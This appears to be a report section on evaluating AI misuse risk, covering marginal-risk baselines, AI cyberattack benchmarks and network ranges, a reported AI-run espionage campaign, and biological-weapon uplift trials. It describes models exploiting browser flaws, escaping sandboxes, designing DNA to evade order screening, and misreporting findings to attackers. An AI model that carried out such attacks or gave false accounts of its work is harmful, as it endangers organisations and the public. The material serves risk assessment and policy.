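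Agent tasks are suited to testing for harms that a model could carry out by itself. They leave out what a person would contribute, so they can understate the danger from a skilled attacker who steps in when the model gets stuck. They can also overstate the danger if the simulated target is easier to attack than a real one. One of the 16 researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed asked of a hacking study "who cares about the uplift that's given?" if the environment was unrealistic.

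NIST warns that simple tests may suggest dangers that more realistic tests do not confirm. Simple tests are most useful for deciding what to investigate further. A low score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and a high score is a reason to run a trial.

### The dispute over the baseline

Evaluators also disagree about the baseline, which is the set of tools they compare a model's help against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides developers' baselines into two types. A "pre-AI" baseline is fixed at a date before today's AI systems, such as 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as new ones come out.

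In the earlier example, the chance of success for each of 1,000 novices rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. Suppose this happened over six model releases, each adding 0.15 expected successes a year, and that developers consider any increase below 0.5 acceptable. Every release passes if it is compared only with the model before it. But compared with the world before the first release, the total increase is 0.9, and it exceeded 0.5 at the fourth release.

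*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the main argument for a fixed baseline. It opposes using existing models as the baseline, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It calls comparing each such release with the last "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

A current baseline is useful because it shows what a decision about this model would change. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding this one deprives honest users without stopping the criminal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view of open-weight models that only replicate cheap, accessible capabilities. It also acknowledges that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later weaken a model's protections through further training.

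*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in them to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly. Meta's provision was the strongest. A model reached its critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft compared its models with tools including current open-weight models. Google DeepMind allowed weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models with weak security.

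OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two approaches. They used the fixed baselines already described to decide whether a capability was dangerous, but their 2025 policies allowed them to relax safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI would do so only if the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

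Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish this, because it would have to measure a rival's model and safeguards from outside. Even if the two models were equally capable, relaxing safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects marginal risk as an established concept, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking.

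That goes too far, because a developer needs to know whether holding back a model would prevent any harm, and only a comparison with a current baseline can show that. But a government needs to know whether the total danger is acceptable, and that requires a baseline that stays fixed. Evaluators could measure uplift against both baselines in one trial by giving one group the internet alone, a second the best model already available, and a third the new model. A trial that blocks all AI tools measures uplift against something close to the fixed baseline, whether or not its designers intended to choose that baseline.

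### Novices, experts and states

Most uplift trials on misuse recruit people with little skill. Hong and colleagues chose laboratory novices, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a degree in the relevant science. For hacking, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of 157 people, commissioned by UK AISI, on uplift to lower-skilled attackers.

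Novices are easier to recruit but still hard to test. Real attackers will not volunteer, so students and other law-abiding people stand in for them. Success at a whole attack may also be too rare to measure. In the invented example, a trial would need more than 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. Researchers therefore test easier steps, where more people succeed, and use the results to infer the chance of success at the whole attack.

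A trial would need only about 140 people per group to detect the experts' rise from 5% to 15%. But for the most advanced biological work, Anthropic's policy puts the number of leading specialists at perhaps a few hundred worldwide, so a trial would need most of them. Their time is expensive, and those who know most about weapons may be unable to discuss their work outside a classified setting.

Uplift is even harder to measure for states. A state weapons programme is a single organisation with secret staff and facilities, so researchers cannot split it into a test group and a control group. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the programme could already do without the model. Evaluators have to ask specialists which obstacles the programme faces and whether a model removes them, which produces an informed judgement rather than a measured success rate.

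The lack of trials does not mean the uplift is small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain proportionally less than novices, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

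## How capable are models as attackers of computer systems?

The best AI models can break into a well-defended test network without human help. Two OpenAI models did so in every completed run of the hardest test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Eight months earlier, AISI had only just seen a model finish a much easier test for the first time.

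Hacking became the leading concern partly because it is well suited to how developers train models. An attack takes place entirely on computers, and its success is easy to check, for example by testing whether a stolen password opens an account. During training, a computer can score a huge number of attempts and reward the ones that work, whereas a laboratory experiment may take days and needs a person to run it. Models also learn from vast amounts of code, because programming is one of their most valuable uses. Training a model to find and repair bugs teaches it much of what an attacker needs.

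### Narrow tasks and task length

AISI's narrow tasks test individual skills, such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target.

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten years.

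The UK AI Security Institute found that models solved just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. Models first solved an expert task in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 68.6% on expert tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that all the leading models had fully solved the basic tasks by February, so those tasks no longer distinguish between them.

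AISI also uses METR's method of measuring a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

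AISI most recently estimated, in February 2026, that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Other researchers have found similar rates. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

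Even the 4.7-month figure may be out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed far above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one because its tasks are too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published doubling time therefore describes the models of 2025 better than those of today.

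### ExploitBench

Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. Many flaws just make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes much more skill. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets toward that control.

Their test uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code inside web pages in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of a round of thinking and one action. There are 16 separate achievements, which fall into five stages:

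| Stage | What the model has to achieve | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Make the browser engine run the flawed code | Records which lines of code ran |
| Trigger | Make the flawed version crash or misbehave | Runs the same input on the fixed version and compares |
| Control inside the sandbox | Read and change memory within the engine's protected area | Uses random values that the model cannot know in advance |
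| Control outside the sandbox | Read and change memory anywhere in the program | Uses new random values outside the protected area |
| Takeover | Redirect the program and run any code the attacker chooses, known as arbitrary code execution | Requires proof that the code ran |

The grader is automatic and ignores a model's own account of what it has done, so a false claim of success earns nothing.

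In May 2026 Lee and Brumley reported that the eight publicly available models they tested routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control, and it did so on only one of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved it on 18. The public models also did much better on some types of flaw than on others, while Mythos Preview succeeded across all the types.

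The scores then rose quickly. By July the leading models averaged 20 takeovers out of 41, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Overall scores are higher than the takeover rate because they also give credit for earlier stages. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% with no takeovers, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

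The flaws behind that result date from 2024 onwards, so Astra might have seen discussions of them, or even finished exploits, in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop may mean that Astra had partly memorised the older answers, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

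One result from the new test is hard to attribute to memory. While attacking the known flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

### CAISI's combined score

ExploitBench is one of several tests that CAISI, the US testing centre, combines into a single score for hacking. The method draws on item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. It puts task difficulty and model ability on the same scale, and the distance between them determines a model's chance of succeeding at a task.

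On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. In its simplest form, the rule is

odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose score equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, or odds of 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has 10 times the odds, which is a chance of about 91%. On a harder task, where the weaker model has a 10% chance, its odds are 1 to 9, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 9 and its chance is about 53%. If the weaker model has a 1% chance, the stronger one has about 9%.

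The method lets CAISI compare models that have taken different tests, and in its July comparison the leading American closed models were ahead of the Chinese ones. But the accuracy of the result depends on the tasks used. UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's score from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error. Similarly, if a model solves every task, its results set only a lower limit on its ability.

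Booz Allen Hamilton publishes its own ranking, the Cyber Weapon Index. The consultancy sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears.

### Attacks on whole networks

A real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days. AISI tests whether models can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. A model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

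In the joint July assessment, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. Of the best two, one finished the whole attack in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. AISI reported that a full-length attempt by one of Anthropic's earlier Opus models cost about $85. A later version of Mythos Preview solved AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which every earlier model had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts.

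The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. Its designers planted a route to the goal, nobody is defending the network, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. AISI planted no route through this range, which has software that detects attacks on individual machines, a dedicated computer for administrators, and separate systems for managing corporate, administrative and research accounts.

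Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received one goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

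Several details make the result less alarming. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real networks contain mistakes too, but because of this one, Zero Energy did not fully test whether a model could get past the outer defences.

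The biggest omission is a human security team. Zero Energy's detection software ran automatically, and nobody was there to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out. This matters because models have improved little at avoiding detection, at least between two recent generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models and worked with OpenAI on this assessment, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of the company's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. On simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%.

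Other limits of the Zero Energy test may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It tested the models alone and did not measure uplift, which is how much a model would help a human attacker. The NCSC still took the result seriously, and in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) it told all organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they face.

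### Mythos Preview and flaws in real software

The turning point in official concern came in April 2026, before any Astra model was public. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview and decided to provide it only through Project Glasswing, a programme whose vetted partners were cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software.

The company's reason was the model's ability to attack software that people actually use. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes how Mythos Preview found zero-days in both open-source and commercial software and wrote working exploits for them, with very little human guidance. The model also scored close to the maximum on nearly all existing hacking tests. According to LeoDex, Mozilla reported that the model had found more than 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

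Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI looked into the dispute in June and found that some sceptics had been talking about an earlier, weaker version of the model. Others had compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on tests where both scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Once Epoch AI added harder tests such as ExploitBench to its combined index, Mythos Preview showed a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

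Anthropic reported that its later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's own hacking tests and was the strongest cyber model it had released by then.

Irregular's tests are the clearest evidence of how often a current model succeeds against real products. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, the JavaScript engine of a common browser, and a modern mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

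OpenAI reached a more worrying conclusion about the same model, deciding that Astra was its first to reach the highest cyber level in its safety framework. In tests led by experts, Astra built a complete chain of exploits against a hardened browser, so that opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

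The two accounts may differ because the targets were different, or because OpenAI's experts helped direct the work. For the browser flaw that Irregular described, the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a layer of protection that Astra got through in OpenAI's tests. Together, the results suggest that the best models can sometimes defeat strong defences but can't yet do so reliably against a chosen target.

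### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented espionage campaign run largely by AI predates all of these models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six key decisions in each campaign.

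The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its findings. The account relies on Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot easily check its estimate of how much of the work the model did.

The campaign shows why a model's short time horizon offers little reassurance. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, could reliably complete only 16-minute tasks on its own. But a long operation consists largely of short tasks, and a state has people who can connect them.

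On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They reportedly used Artex, the program drawing the most attention, in an attack on the European Commission.

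These attacks are much less sophisticated than the laboratory results. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The agents changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that even the AI models that reached real systems by accident during safety tests in the summer of 2026, including those in the Hugging Face break-in, mostly used basic methods such as exposed passwords.

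The gap may exist because most attackers don't have unrestricted access to the best models, and because they may not need it while so many organisations neglect basic security. Access may not stay limited, since AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed ones by only four to seven months.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and there is good evidence that they are. Mozilla's discoveries are one example. In another, the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update.

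But models may be worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. Compagna (2026), of Endor Labs, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. The model produced working code in 59.8% of them but secure code in only 19.0%, which means much of its working code was still open to attack. Endor Labs sells code-security products, so it has an interest in such findings.

A published patch can also endanger organisations that are slow to install it, because it can show attackers where the flaw is. ExploitBench gives models the patch and tests how well they can use this clue. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a patch and attackers take 40 days to turn it into an exploit. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, and it would have to install the patch within 21 days to keep its exposure at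 20. Record numbers of patches therefore make software safer for organisations that update quickly, but give attackers more opportunities against those that don't.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defence also involves organisational problems. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can try another target, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems without supervision might lose access to patients' records.

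In its analysis of Mythos Preview, the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that attackers need only one flaw, so defenders must fix them all. This is true of breaking in but less so afterwards, because an intruder usually has to take many further steps unnoticed, and any of them may reveal the attack. Better monitoring is therefore a promising use of AI for defenders, particularly if models remain mediocre at avoiding detection.

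The evidence so far covers only a few months. Software makers began issuing patches at record rates after an intelligence warning in June, but by September cyberattacks had not risen comparably. In early November officials had not seen a corresponding increase in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later. It does not necessarily contradict the earlier statements, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

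The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged it highly likely that AI would make attackers faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale, though it would probably not change their aims. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

For the next year or two, attackers probably have the advantage over organisations that are slow to patch, while large software companies with early access to the best models are in a much stronger position. In the longer run, defenders could gain more than attackers, because companies can use models to find and remove flaws before releasing software. That would do little for the hospitals and power stations that keep old equipment running for decades, often after its maker has stopped issuing patches.

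## How much do models help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

AI models help people write much better plans for dangerous biological work, but no trial has shown that they enable novices to carry it out. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with the best models of mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the core work than novices with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the published trials of 2026 models have tested written plans instead of laboratory work.

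Researchers know less about how much models help with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and an assessment of the chemical risk can rest on the opinions of two or three experts. They know even less about nuclear weapons, because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge.

### From plan to release

Someone who wants to use a biological weapon has to plan the attack, acquire the materials, produce the agent and release it. People fail at these stages for different reasons, and each kind of test covers only part of this process.

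| Stage | What stops most people | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Telling a workable approach from one that will fail | Question sets, written plans, expert red-teaming |
| Acquisition | Getting materials and equipment past suppliers' checks | Written acquisition plans, tests against the screening of DNA orders |
| Production | Laboratory skill, and the judgement to fix failed experiments | Troubleshooting questions, laboratory trials with harmless organisms |
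| Release | Spreading the agent so that it harms many people | Experts' ratings of written plans |

Evaluators test planning most, because it needs only a computer. For release they have little beyond expert opinion.

An attack fails if any one stage fails, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan, 20% of acquiring what it needs, 1% of making the agent and 20% of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance is one in 25,000. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 40% quadruples the overall chance, to one in 6,250. Production is still the main obstacle, and a model that raised the chance of making the agent from 1% to 10% would increase the overall chance tenfold. Trials that measure only planning can't show whether a model helps with production.

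### The first trials

Two studies from early 2024 found little or no effect. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 36 people planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. Experts then rated the plans. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models had their safeguards on, and their refusals hindered the participants.

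OpenAI avoided that problem by giving some participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences weren't significant either, but the experts seemed to gain more than the students, and later tests have made that pattern more important.

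Both studies are now history. They tested models much weaker than today's, with samples too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Better than experts on paper

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and scientists confirmed in a laboratory that some could work. A model can write such a protocol in seconds, compared with several hours for an expert.

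Models also help the people who use them. In the institute's study, access to a model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7. This result covers only planning, because the participants did not have to carry out their protocols.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested a wider range of computer-based work. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten novices had no scientific background and alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one of the two conditions.

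The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

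Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the others were probably rejecting good answers.

One test showed no benefit from using the models. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, part of the uplift in the other tests came from help with finding the right literature, which a group that already has a specialist needs less.

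### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues tested whether models' help with written tasks carries over to the laboratory. The three core tasks in their eight-week trial were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 novices who could use models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, but excluding people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion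 rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slight handicap to a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

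The low success rates surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

There is little other laboratory evidence. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* compared novices who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with novices who had only the internet, but was too small to yield a statistically significant result. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success at growing cells. Where the link does exist, it may be because more diligent novices use the model more.

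### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The forecast for newer models depends on what explains the trial's main result. If a lack of physical skill held the novices back, better models will change little. If the models gave poor advice, or the trial was too small to detect their help, newer models could make a large difference.

The argument that physical skill matters rests on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. A written protocol may include checking that cells look healthy, but a novice who has never seen healthy cells can't do that reliably. Videos can show what text can't, which may be why both groups in the trial preferred YouTube to any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

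In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that bad advice from the models helps explain the result. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on DNA assembly, the only one of the trial's five tasks in which the internet group had the higher success rate.

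In the original analysis, 56 of the novices with models had asked for the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them completed the task. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used those. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), so clumsy laboratory work explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

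The models of mid-2025 often made mistakes in choosing the pieces, even though this is a purely computational problem that should suit a language model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly worded questions, which novices are likely to ask.

This weakens the case that physical skill is the only barrier, but doesn't refute it, because 17 of the 29 people who had the right approach still failed. That group's 41% success rate may also overstate how well the other participants would have done with better advice, since novices careful enough to catch a model's error may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

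Tacit knowledge also covers too wide a range of skills to be treated as a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques can be learned in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills.

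The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few novices in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and an inventory of materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, all while avoiding discovery.

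The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with current models and more people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. That is well outside the range Hong and colleagues estimated for 2025 models. Nobody has measured whether this is also true of 2026 models.

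### What trials of 2026 models have found

Few developers run human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus an unrestricted version of Claude. A later, larger trial by Amazon found no material uplift over the internet for biological weapons.

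Anthropic's trials of its 2026 models recruited people with more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reported these averages:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures out of 18 |
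|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best attempt contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

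The size of this uplift depends on whether one counts working protocols or errors. Mythos Preview did not increase the number of working protocols, because a protocol with four fatal errors still fails, just like one with seven. But protocols written with it had about a third fewer errors than those written with Opus 4.6, and someone who tests and repairs a protocol will finish sooner if it has fewer errors. The groups were also small, and people with the older Opus 4.5 did better than people with Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

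Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 did best in an exercise about defence. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all with doctorates, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. According to Anthropic, two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all the teams with plant disease specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

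No team worked without the model, so the saving is only an estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. With so few teams, one unusually good biologist could have decided either result. Still, both exercises suggest that a good model can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least on paper.

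Mythos 5 was less useful to people who lacked expertise. Five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The teams felt it had helped least with acquisition and production, the stages with the most physical obstacles.

One automated test related to acquisition measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past suppliers' checks on orders and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that a passing score means the DNA would function.

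Experts who have worked with these models describe them as fast, well-read assistants with poor judgement. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median biology expert gave both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 a 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave either model a 4, which would mean it provides insights that few experts in the world could. The reviewers complained that the models preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and presented guesses as confidently as established facts. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward.

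### Experts and design tools

If catching a model's mistakes takes expertise, experts may gain more from the model than novices do. The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first, so trials with novices measure the wrong thing. An expert starts much closer to a weapon and may need help with only one or two steps.

This argument is weak because there are far fewer experts than novices, and most experts have careers and colleagues that make an attack unlikely. But trials with novices could miss the danger completely if the first person to succeed with a model's help is a trained biologist. No published laboratory trial has measured how much current models help trained biologists.

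In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases show that some of the people who use models for risky biology are professionals, but they don't establish that any of the scientists intended harm, because legitimate research can involve the same work.

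Experts can also use specialised design tools, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. The most striking example is King and colleagues' (2026) bacteriophage study, described earlier. About one in 18 of the genomes they tested produced a working virus, and that rate is high enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs.

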